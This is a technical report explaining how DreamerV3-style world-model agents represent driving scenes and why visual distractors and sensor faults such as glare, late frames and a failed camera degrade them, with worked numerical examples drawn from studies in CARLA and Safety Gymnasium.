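# Robustness of model-based reinforcement learning agents to distractors and sensor noise in driving simulators

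## How a driving agent with a learned world model works

Reinforcement learning trains a program called an agent. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Over many trials, it learns to favour actions that earn more reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow each action. Driving researchers usually train agents in a simulator because the car may crash many times during training.

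Distractors and sensor noise affect the world model in particular. A street contains many things irrelevant to driving, such as clouds and moving shadows, and the model may use its capacity to represent them. Glare, dirt or a slow data link can also make the camera observations wrong. The harm from either problem depends on what the model computes at each moment and what the agent uses the model for.

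### Acting without seeing everything

A driving agent never has the whole situation in front of it. A parked van hides the pedestrian behind it, and a single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. The usual formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, a study whose method goes by the name WISER, write it as

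$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, r, \Omega, O)$$

where $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions, $T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ the probability of each next state, and $r$ the reward. $\Omega$ and $O$ describe how a state gives rise to sensor data. The agent receives the sensor data $x_t$ and never the state $s_t$ itself. One frame is rarely enough to act on, so the agent needs some running summary of what it has observed so far.

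Most learned driving agents don't use a world model. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They found that more than 80% rely on model-free methods, which learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly from experience, without predicting how the street will change. Two of these methods appear again later in this report. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected, and clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains its policy against a learned estimate of future reward, with a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

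A model-based agent does predict this and can practise on its own predictions, so in principle it needs less actual driving to learn. Delavari and colleagues say that model-free methods are popular because they are easier to implement and robust in practice, and that model-based methods are underexplored in CARLA. There are few model-based drivers to study, which is probably why few people have tested how noise affects them.

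### One time step in DreamerV3

The world-model agent in WISER's driving tests is DreamerV3. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented it as a general algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and ran it with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, including robot locomotion, Atari games and Minecraft. *Nature* later published the work as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. DreamerV3 remains a standard reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of agents that learn inside a compact internal state.

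That internal state, called the latent state, consists of a memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$. A recurrent neural network updates the memory deterministically at every step, while the model samples the code from a probability distribution it computes. The code is a vector of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. A world model with this structure is called a recurrent state-space model (RSSM).

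Suppose the car is approaching a stop line and has just braked. The next step runs in this order.

The memory comes first. The network combines the old memory, the old code and the action just taken:

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

($\phi$ stands for all the learned parameters of the world model.) No new sensor data has entered yet. From the memory alone the model can already form an expectation of the current code, the prior:

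$$\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

After braking, the prior should favour codes that stand for a slower car and a nearer stop line. Then the new frame $x_t$ arrives. An encoder, for images a convolutional network, combines it with the memory and gives the posterior, the estimate after looking:

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

If the street looks as the model predicted, the prior and posterior are nearly the same. If a cyclist has unexpectedly appeared from behind a van, they differ. The size of this difference, called the model's surprise, also increases when a camera fails.

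Last comes the action. The actor, a separate network, reads the latent state and samples steering and speed commands from its policy:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

In Hafner and colleagues' agent, the actor picks an action immediately, without lookahead planning. The cycle then starts again, with $z_t$ and $a_t$ used to compute the next memory. Because the actor never receives the camera image, it cannot respond to anything the latent state leaves out, and errors in that state can affect the driving.

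### What happens only in training

Nothing so far explains why $z_t$ should contain anything useful. Three further networks see to that, each reading the latent state. The decoder $p_\phi(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ redraws the observation, the reward predictor $p_\phi(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ estimates the reward, and the continue predictor $p_\phi(\hat{c}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ estimates whether the episode goes on or ends, for instance in a collision. The world model trains on stored sequences of past driving, and its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has three parts:

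$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathrm{E}_{q_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\beta_{\text{pred}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta_{\text{dyn}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \beta_{\text{rep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

with weights $\beta_{\text{pred}} = 1$, $\beta_{\text{dyn}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{rep}} = 0.1$. With $Q_t$ short for the posterior and $P_t$ for the prior, the parts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\big(\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p_\phi(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p_\phi(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big)$$

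$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(Q_t) \,\|\, P_t]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[Q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(P_t)]\big)$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalises errors in reconstructing the observation, estimating the reward and predicting the end of the episode. Its first term, the reconstruction loss, covers the whole image, including patches that don't matter for driving.

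The other two parts both contain the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same codes, $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and large when $q$ puts weight on codes to which $p$ gives almost no probability. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats one distribution as constant while the other is trained. The dynamics loss moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the codes easier to predict.

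The model can trivially minimize both KL terms by encoding no information, which leaves nothing to predict. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) guards against this. Once the divergence falls below the floor, these terms stop affecting training, which then concentrates on the prediction loss. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior, so that neither can become completely certain and the divergence cannot spike. They report that earlier world models needed a strong representation weight for complex three-dimensional scenes, which contain many details irrelevant to control, and a weak one for games in which single pixels may decide the outcome. They found that combining the floor with a small representation weight removed the need to retune across their own tasks.

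The actor learns elsewhere, in imagined futures. Training starts from the latent state of some stored moment and then runs the model forward with no frames at all: the actor chooses an action, the memory updates, the prior supplies the next code, and the reward and continue predictors score the result. Hafner and colleagues use a prediction horizon of 16 steps. At ten frames per second that is 1.6 seconds of driving, so a further network, the critic, estimates the reward that lies beyond it. The return that the actor tries to raise blends the two:

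$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma c_t v_t + \lambda\,\gamma c_t R_{t+1}^\lambda$$

Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $\lambda$ sets how much the return relies on it, and $\gamma = 0.997$ is the discount factor per step. A reward 333 steps ahead therefore counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

So the three activities use different parts of the machinery:

| Part | World-model training | Imagined futures | Driving |
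|---|---|---|---|
| Memory update | yes | yes | yes |
| Encoder (posterior) | yes | starting state only | yes |
| Dynamics predictor (prior) | yes | yes | no |
| Decoder | yes | no | no |
| Reward and continue predictors | yes | yes | no |
| Critic | no | yes | no |
| Actor | no | yes | yes |

While driving, a standard DreamerV3 agent needs to run only the memory update, the encoder and the actor. It does not use the prior and the decoder at that stage, although they provide the model's prediction of the current moment. Zollicoffer and colleagues' method relies on running them during driving too.

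### Distractors, sensor noise, and what training has covered

A distractor is something present in the scene that does not matter to the task. For example, when a cloud's shadow moves across the road, the camera records it correctly, but the right steering angle does not change. Sensor noise is an error added by the sensor or its data link. Low sun can whiten the frame, mud can cover a corner of the lens, or the link can deliver the same stale image for half a second. Rain is a distractor when it falls on the pavement and noise when a drop on the lens hides the car ahead.

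In the notation above, a distractor is a part of the state $s_t$ that changes by its own rules and does not affect the reward, and $O$ transmits it faithfully. Sensor noise is a change in $O$. The difference matters for the remedy because a model could in principle learn to predict a cloud's shadow and ignore it, but a white frame no longer contains the information the agent needs. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. For instance, Zollicoffer and colleagues describe noisy sensors as distracting the agent.

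It also matters whether the agent saw the corruption in training. An agent trained under passing clouds has had the chance to learn that shadows are harmless, but one trained only under an even grey sky may brake when it first sees a hard-edged shadow at test time. The same goes for noise. In their driving experiments, Zollicoffer and colleagues include a comparison agent whose training data contained Gaussian noise, random pixel-level variation of the kind a camera produces in low light. That agent has seen grainy frames, but a frame turned white by glare is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the agent's training data.

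Some unseen conditions are less novel than others, though. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained agents on clear days, at clear sunsets, in daytime rain and just after rain, and kept two unseen conditions for testing, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. The agents had already seen rain and sunsets separately, so the second condition is new mainly as a combination, which makes it a much easier test than blanking out the camera.

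### CARLA

CARLA (Car Learning to Act), which Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on the commercial game engine Unreal Engine 4, simulates a town with buildings, vehicles, street signs and pedestrians, who mostly keep to the pavement but may cross anywhere. The first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. It offered 18 combinations of two lighting conditions and nine kinds of weather. At every step, the agent receives sensor readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands.

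The experimenter chooses the reward. In the original reinforcement-learning test, it was a weighted sum of five terms, which rewarded speed and progress towards the goal and penalised collision damage, driving on the pavement and driving in the opposite lane. The agent in that test was model-free and trained for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. It was free to ignore traffic lights and speed limits.

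CARLA suits noise experiments because the user chooses the sensors and can alter each one separately. The 2017 version offered colour cameras and "pseudo-sensors" that read depth and object classes directly from the simulation. Delavari and colleagues list LiDAR (laser ranging), radar, GPS and inertial sensors among the later additions. The appendix to the preprint *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) lists seven inputs for its CARLA agent: LiDAR, a forward camera, a collision detector and four bird's-eye views, which show the road from above with other vehicles, traffic signals or waypoints drawn in. No real car has a sensor like that, so an agent with one working bird's-eye view still has information it would lack on a public road.

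### Safety Gymnasium and SafeDreamer

Safety Gymnasium is a set of much simpler worlds for studying agents that must earn reward while staying within a safety limit. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed it from Safety Gym, an earlier OpenAI suite. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with one actuator for turning and another for going forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. In a Goal task, the robot travels to a marked spot, which moves elsewhere once the robot reaches it. In a Button task, the robot has to touch whichever button is lit.

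Unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard zone, hitting a pillar or knocking a vase, incurs a cost separate from the reward. Moving objects that the suite calls gremlins also obstruct the agent. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward $J^R(\pi)$ subject to $J^C(\pi) \le b$, where $J^C$ is the expected cost and $b$ the limit. Cost is tracked separately because earning reward conflicts with staying safe. On the first Car Goal task, with a cost limit of 25, Ji and colleagues measured a reward of 32.57 and a cost of 58.91 for ordinary PPO. A version of PPO with a penalty for exceeding the limit reduced the cost to 9.84, but the reward fell to 14.57.

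Safety Gymnasium is a safe-navigation benchmark, and Ji and colleagues group its Goal and Button tasks under "Safety Navigation". Some papers nevertheless treat it as a driving simulator. Zollicoffer and colleagues, for example, group it with CARLA as "self-driving simulation domains". They use Goal and Button tasks for its Point robot and a Goal task for its Car robot, with three overlapping camera views. These tasks have no lanes, traffic lights or right of way. They can show whether a small wheeled robot still finds its way round obstacles when a camera fails, but a good score is weak evidence that an agent could handle a junction with traffic.

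*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), the world-model agent made for this benchmark, adds to DreamerV3 a predictor for the cost of each latent state and a second critic for long-run cost. One variant plans while it acts. It samples hundreds of 15-step action sequences, runs them through the world model, and discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. From the rest it favours the sequences with the highest predicted reward, refines the search over six rounds, and carries out only the first action before planning again. If too few sequences look safe, it ranks them all by lowest cost instead. Unlike plain DreamerV3, this variant therefore runs the prior and the reward predictor while driving. Another variant avoids the planning delay by handling the trade-off between reward and cost during training. Its actor learns in imagination under a penalty that adapts to the cost,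 and then acts without planning.

After 2 million training steps on five camera-only tasks, the variant without planning earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an older safe world-model agent, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. Huang and colleagues also ran it in MetaDrive, a true driving simulator. It reached its destination in all ten test drives with an average cost of 2.2 per drive, while PPO with safety built into its reward arrived 72% of the time with a cost of 14.1. Their ablations suggest that safety depended heavily on the quality of the world model, including the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state.

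But they trained and tested on the same roadway, and varied only the vehicles' starting positions. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that Safety Gymnasium and SafeDreamer also assume identical training and test environments. The agent achieved its near-zero costs with cameras that worked equally well throughout.

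## Why distractors take up the model's capacity in training

A distractor can harm a driving agent even when every camera works, because the world model learns to reconstruct it. DreamerV3's reconstruction loss adds up the errors between the reconstructed and real frames over every pixel value, so an error in a cloud counts as much as an equal error in the brake lights of the car ahead. Driving well depends on a few patches of the image, and the only direct signal of how well the car is driving is one reward per step.

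Some invented numbers show how lopsided this can get. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Suppose the car ahead covers 1% of them, about 123, while clouds and their shadows cover 40%, about 4,915. If the model leaves the car out and paints bare road in its place, the squared error might be 0.1 per value. If it draws the clouds slightly blurred, the error might be only 0.01 per value. The totals are

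$$\text{car missing: } 123 \times 0.1 \approx 12 \qquad\qquad \text{clouds blurred: } 4915 \times 0.01 \approx 49$$

A model that can capture only the clouds or the car in detail lowers its loss more by capturing the clouds. The error on the car would have to reach 0.4 per value for the two to add equally to the loss. The reward is unlikely to change this. If the loss also included the squared error of the reward estimate, that estimate would have to be wrong by 7 points to add as much as the blurred clouds.

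This in turn harms the actor. If the latent states don't represent a car, the actor trains on an imagined road with no car on it, and nothing in those states explains any collision the model predicts.

### What the latent state keeps

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, call this tendency reconstruction bias. They looked for it in NoisyShape, a toy environment unrelated to driving. Each frame shows one geometric shape. The agent's actions change the shape's form, size and colour, while its position jumps at random. They trained DreamerV3 in this environment, then trained probes, small networks that each predict one attribute from the latent state. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a probe predicted the form correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

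| Background | With the frame in view | After 15 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, shape in a fixed place | 100% | 100% |
| Blank, shape jumping at random | 99.9% | 67.6% |
| Random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% |
| Video played in order | 78.0% | 27.0% |

As the pixel counts predict, the model retained large parts of the image better than small ones. When a video played behind the shape, the model lost the shape's form almost completely within 15 imagined steps but kept the background. In a version with 20 possible backgrounds, a probe identified the current one from the latent state 82% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. When the frame contained a large and a small shape, the probe identified the small one only 40% of the time, even when the model was given the frame.

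Two things limit what this shows about driving. First, the rewards in NoisyShape were random numbers, so nothing in training indicated that the shape was important, whereas a driving agent at least gets a penalty for a crash. Second, pixel count alone doesn't explain the second row of the table, where a third of the answers were wrong after 15 imagined steps even though the background was blank. The random jumps alone caused those errors, so it also matters whether the model can predict its input.

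### Random noise and predictable motion

The world model handles a patch of random flicker differently from a bank of clouds that drifts steadily across the sky, even when the two distractors have equal area.

The prior cannot predict the flicker, so to reconstruct it the model must put a new description in the code $z_t$ at every step, which raises the KL divergence between posterior and prior. The code is also far too small to describe thousands of independent random values. Zhang and colleagues used 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which can carry at most $32 \ln 32 \approx 111$ nats. For most of the flicker, the model can do no better than draw the average colour, and learning cannot reduce the error that remains.

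The drifting clouds add much less to the loss. Once the memory $h_t$ holds their position and speed, the prior can predict the next code and the KL divergence stays low. The reconstruction also improves, so every part of the loss falls. But the memory and the dynamics network now use part of their capacity to model the clouds, and no term in the loss penalizes this.

The penalty on unpredictable detail is weak because the representation loss has a weight of only 0.1. Filling the whole code with such detail would add about 11 to the encoder's loss, less than the 49 at stake in the clouds example above. So the model may well store random detail whenever a short description of it improves the reconstructed image. The NoisyShape result supports this, since DreamerV3 recorded the shape's position precisely even though it was random at every step and useless for prediction.

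Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of background on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks in which simulated bodies learn to walk, run or balance. They put real video behind the body, either playing it in order or showing a random frame of the clip at every step. Averaged over their six main tasks, DreamerV3 scored about 826 with the ordinary background, 247 with random frames and 165 with video in order, where a perfect episode scores about 1,000. The agents with ordered video did worse than those with random frames on four of the six tasks, despite having three times as many training steps.

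That supports the idea that predictable scenery tends to be more harmful than unpredictable scenery. The order was reversed in Reacher, another task, where an arm has to touch a fixed target. DreamerV3 scored 881 there with ordered video and 450 with random frames. The longer training may explain some of that gap. Each average also comes from only three training runs per task.

Predictability is also not enough to determine what the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues classify image content by whether it is predictable, whether the agent controls it, and whether it affects the reward. The car ahead and a cloud's shadow may both move predictably, and the agent controls neither. They differ only in whether they affect the reward, which a model cannot learn from observations alone.

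### A background built to be predictable and useless

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built an environment to target this weakness. They started with the DeepMind Control tasks Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged body has to run fast, and Hopper Stand, in which a one-legged body has to stay upright. The background was one of 2,500 pictures, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured cells.

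Hutson and colleagues divided the episode into 625 moments and the first component of the agent's previous action into 4 ranges, then assigned each of the 625 × 4 combinations its own background picture. The background is intricate but entirely predictable from the time and the last action, and it contains no information that helps the body move. They compare it to a person's own shadow and call the environment Reafferent, a term from biology for sensations that an animal's own movements cause.

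They tested DreamerV3 and several agents designed to cope with distractions. One was the agent that Deng, Jang and Ahn presented in *DreamerPro* (2022). It does without image reconstruction, and its designers reported that under complex backgrounds it did better overall than the leading contrastive agents, which learn by telling matching observations from mismatched ones. Hutson and colleagues also ran DrQv2, a model-free agent. The scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

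| Agent | Cheetah Run, ordinary | Cheetah Run, Reafferent | Hopper Stand, ordinary | Hopper Stand, Reafferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 ± 136 | 158 ± 46 | 867 ± 16 | 5 ± 4 |
| DreamerPro | 908 ± 2 | 40 ± 9 | 890 ± 11 | 4 ± 1 |
| DrQv2 (model-free) | 736 ± 17 | 565 ± 36 | 753 ± 207 | 210 ± 354 |

In its redrawn images, DreamerV3 reproduced the coloured grid accurately but blurred the cheetah or lost it in the background, especially in positions where the outcome of a movement was uncertain. As a control, Hutson and colleagues showed DreamerV3 the same pictures in random order, and it learned to run. So the harm came more from the rule that made the background learnable than from the clutter itself.

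The environment is an extreme case, and its distraction, unlike a passing cloud, depends on the agent's own actions. The closest equivalent on a road might be the car's own shadow. DreamerV3's score on the ordinary Cheetah Run task is also suspiciously low, since Zhang and colleagues measured 895 on the same task. But the drop from 867 to 5 on Hopper Stand is too large for a weak baseline to explain.

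DreamerV3 is still vulnerable to distractors. In *TaskSense* (August 2026), Islam and Huber trained it on six DeepMind Control tasks with five runs each. Its average score was 777 with ordinary backgrounds and 397 with natural images in the background. The drop varied widely by task. Walker Stand hardly changed (977 to 966), while Cheetah Run fell from 885 to 267 and Cartpole Swingup, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright, fell from 849 to 125.

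Islam and Huber drew a new random background at every step, so their test differs from the 2024 one. Their results show that unpredictable scenery can also do serious harm. This is slightly at odds with the control experiment in which DreamerV3 coped with random pictures. Natural images may be harder to separate from a moving body than coarse coloured grids, but neither paper tests that.

### Better prediction, worse control

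In the worked example, the model that draws the clouds and omits the car has the lower loss but is worse for driving. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the agents they studied, the model is trained to make accurate predictions, and the controller then uses it to maximise a reward that was not used in that training. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues proposed training the model and policy on a single objective to address this mismatch.

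The survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen with it. An agent that cannot predict the car ahead will drive badly, but the overall accuracy figure combines errors about that car with errors about everything else. A falling reconstruction loss is therefore poor evidence that a driving agent is improving. Test drives are better evidence, and checking whether other cars appear in the reconstructed frames also helps.

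DreamerV3 is less vulnerable to distractors than the agents of 2020 because its loss includes the reward, but the reward is only a small part of the total loss. Training the policy doesn't correct this imbalance, because the world model and policy have separate objectives. DrQv2 instead learns its image encoder as part of the policy, which Hutson and colleagues give as the reason it was more robust.

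Designers train the world model to reconstruct images as well as predict reward because, according to Islam and Huber, reward prediction alone is a much weaker training signal and often fails to produce a rich enough representation. When a car drives for minutes without incident, its reward carries little information about what a pedestrian looks like, but every frame with a pedestrian in it helps train the decoder.

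### Would a larger model have room for both?

The argument so far assumes that capacity is scarce. In the worked example, a missing car still adds 12 to the loss, so a model with spare capacity would lower its loss further by drawing the car as well. In principle, a large enough network trained for long enough should represent both the car and the distractor. Hutson and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Islam and Huber did not test this in their three experiments with DreamerV3, because none of them varied the model's size with distractors present.

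Lack of storage can hardly be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 lost track of the form in NoisyShape even on a blank background. NoisyShape has only 48 combinations of form, size and colour, which take about 4 nats to describe, and DreamerV3's code can carry 111. Both Hutson and colleagues and Islam and Huber also recovered part of the lost score by changing what the loss counts, while leaving DreamerV3's network almost unchanged.

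Pixel count is not the only cause. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are world models that predict a compact representation of the next observation without reconstructing the image, yet *CF-JEPA* (2026) finds that they remain very susceptible to irrelevant visual distractors. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that predicting in a compact space reduces the pressure to model irrelevant appearance but does not guarantee that the model will ignore it. According to *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026), existing models struggle when several similar-looking objects all move in plausible ways and only some matter to the task. This is common in traffic. A car in the agent's lane and one beyond the central barrier look alike and obey the same physics, so extra capacity would help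 the model predict both but would not indicate which one to brake for.

The closest measurements of how model size affects resistance to distractors come from language models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested models of one family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on questions padded with distracting text. Larger models generally resisted distraction better, but the gains were uneven, and the two largest performed almost identically. Language models are a weak guide to world models for driving, so this is at most a hint that increasing size brings limited returns.

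For driving, object size may matter more than model size. Zhang and colleagues shrank the bodies in two control tasks to a quarter of their usual area. DreamerV3 still learned about as well with ordinary backgrounds, but with video backgrounds it scored lower than it did with full-sized bodies. The same was true of the two other agents. A distant pedestrian also takes up little of the image, and the street behind them is not a plain background.

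## How sensor noise spreads through the agent's state

Distractors do most of their harm during training. Sensor noise can harm even a well-trained agent because DreamerV3 computes each latent state partly from the previous one, so an error in one frame can affect later states.

### One corrupted frame

Suppose a trained agent is approaching a stationary car when low sun turns the camera image white for a single frame. The agent computes the memory $h_t$ and the prior for that step before it uses the white frame, so both still represent the stationary car.

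The encoder then turns the white image into features unlike any it produced in training. The model samples the code $z_t$ from the resulting posterior, but because it was trained on clean images, no value of the code represents a camera failure. The sampled code will probably describe some street, perhaps an empty one under a bright sky. The actor therefore receives a correct memory and a false code, and whether the car brakes depends on how much weight the actor's network gives to each.

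The error reaches the memory one step later, since $h_{t+1} = f_\phi(h_t, z_t, a_t)$. The stationary car may fade from $h_{t+1}$, in which case the next prior predicts an open road. The prediction, which was still right during the white frame, is then wrong even though the camera is working again.

The white frame also has effects outside the network. If the car did not brake, it is now closer to the obstacle than it should be, even if the next frame is perfect. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term closed-loop amplification for this process, in which an action changes the real situation, which changes the next observation and decision.

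### A filter with one number

The RSSM changes thousands of numbers at every step, which makes an error hard to follow by hand. A filter that tracks a single number shows the basic pattern, at the price of a large simplification:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{observation} - \text{prediction})$$

The prediction serves as the prior and the new estimate as the posterior. The gain $K$, between 0 and 1, sets how far an observation moves the estimate.

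Say the car ahead is 20 m away, the filter predicts 20 m, and $K = 0.9$. A faulty sensor reads 25 m. The new estimate is 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 24.5 m, which is 4.5 m too high. If the gap stays the same and the filter carries its estimate forward as the next prediction, a correct reading brings the estimate to 24.5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 20.45 m. The table shows the error remaining after each frame, in metres.

| Sensor readings | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
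|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad, then clean | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Bad and clean in turn | 4.5 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| All bad | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With a high gain, the estimate follows a bad frame almost completely and recovers almost completely at the next clean one, but it cannot recover while bad frames continue. A low gain makes the error from a single bad frame smaller but longer-lasting. With $K = 0.2$, the same bad reading moves the estimate by only 1 m, but the filter then needs 11 clean frames to bring the error below 10 cm. If the fault lasts, the error still climbs towards 5 m.

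The filter recovers so fast because each clean reading measures the gap directly. A driving agent must also remember things that the current frame doesn't show. If the white frame arrives just as a pedestrian steps behind a parked van, the clean frames that follow show only the van, so they can't restore the pedestrian to the agent's memory. Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's state loses the position of a hidden obstacle, its model predicts a clear path, and the robot has too little time left to stop.

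### Why the network relies on a failing sensor

A filter can choose its gain sensibly if it knows how accurate its two sources are. For a single step the best choice is

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ that of the sensor's. If the prediction is typically off by 1 m and the sensor by a third of a metre, $K$ = 1/(1 + 0.11) = 0.9. Should the sensor's typical error grow to 5 m, the best gain falls to 1/(1 + 25) ≈ 0.04, and the false reading of 25 m would move the estimate by only 0.19 m. So the filter could cope with the fault if something reported the change in $R$.

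DreamerV3 has no explicit gain. Its weights determine how strongly a frame changes the code, and they were trained on clean frames. Relying on the camera was appropriate for that data, because the frame was usually a better guide to the present than the prediction was. The reconstruction loss also favoured codes that could reproduce the frame, while the representation loss pulled the code only weakly towards the prediction. When the camera fails, the weights stay the same, and the network receives no signal that the camera's errors have grown. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise give their agents no information about the failures they simulate.

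In principle, the network could learn to rely on its memory when the image turns white, but only if its training included white frames. Making the agent rely less on every frame would be a poor remedy, because surprising frames are sometimes correct. When the car ahead brakes hard, for example, a filter with $K = 0.2$ registers only a fifth of the unexpected change in the first frame.

### Several views in one state

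A second or third camera does not automatically solve the problem. The agent in Zollicoffer and colleagues' multi-sensor tests first merges its inputs $y_t^{(1)}, \dots, y_t^{(M)}$ into one encoded observation:

$$x_t = f_{\text{enc}}\big(y_t^{(1)}, \dots, y_t^{(M)}\big)$$

The posterior is conditioned on $x_t$, so the views share a single latent state, and an error in any one view can affect the whole state.

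If three cameras imply gaps of 20, 20 and 25 m and the third is faulty, the median is 20 m, which ignores the faulty camera, while the mean is 21.7 m. If the faulty camera was the most useful one in training and has a weight of 0.8, against 0.1 for each of the others, the weighted mean is 24 m, so the two working cameras lower the estimate by only 1 m. A neural encoder is more flexible than any of these formulas and could learn to behave like the median, but training on clean data does little to encourage this because the cameras' readings never conflict seriously in that data.

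Zollicoffer and colleagues observe that the robot in Safety Gymnasium can still complete its task when one of its three views is corrupted, but that the corrupted view can mislead the policy when it dominates the inference of the latent state. At least one sensor always kept working in their multi-sensor experiments, so the agent always had some uncorrupted data, but it mixed this with the faulty data before the actor could use it.

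### Measuring surprise

The model's surprise at a new frame is the same KL divergence that appears in the training loss:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

A one-dimensional Gaussian gives a feel for the numbers. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

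$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

Let $\sigma = 0.3$, which is close to what the filter with $K = 0.9$ would give if the units are metres. An ordinary frame that moves the mean by 0.2 produces a surprise of about 0.77 nats, while the faulty reading that moves it by 4.5 produces about 10.9. A frame that matches the prediction exactly still produces 0.75 nats because it narrows the estimate. Surprise above this level grows with the square of the shift.

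DreamerV3 uses categorical codes, so its surprise is a sum over the code's variables rather than a formula in $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This surprise is also bounded, because both distributions include a 1% uniform component. A variable with 32 possible values can contribute at most about 8 nats, and a code of 32 such variables at most about 255 nats. Once every variable has reached its limit, a worse frame cannot increase the surprise.

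Zollicoffer and colleagues measured how a world model's surprise responds to noise in CARLA and Safety Gymnasium, sampling 15,000 steps at each noise intensity. Surprise rose with intensity in every environment they tested, and they describe the growth as proportional. This is the main evidence from a driving simulator that a world model's quantities respond to sensor noise. But a trend over thousands of steps does not show how reliably surprise at a single frame would identify a fault. A cyclist's sudden appearance could raise surprise as much as glare does.

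Surprise also depends on a memory that may already be wrong. Suppose the faulty sensor reads 25 m twice in a row. After the first reading the filter predicts 24.5 m, so the second moves the estimate by only 0.45 m. If the prior's standard deviation is again 1 m, the surprise is about 0.85, hardly more than normal. A correct reading of 20 m at the same moment would move the estimate by 4.05 m and score about 9.0. Once a lasting fault has entered the memory, correct readings are more surprising than faulty ones, which matters for any method that uses surprise to choose between sensors.

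### Frames that arrive late

Grainy pixels and late frames cause different errors in the agent's state. Grain changes each pixel independently, so the errors partly cancel when the encoder combines many pixels. Averaging 100 pixels, for example, reduces the noise to a tenth. Averaging doesn't correct a late frame, because the image is sharp but out of date. The encoder processes it correctly, and the state then contains the positions objects had when the frame was captured.

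If a car closes on an obstacle at 10 m/s, a frame that is half a second old shows the gap 5 m too large. The gap appears too large in every delayed frame for as long as the car keeps closing in.

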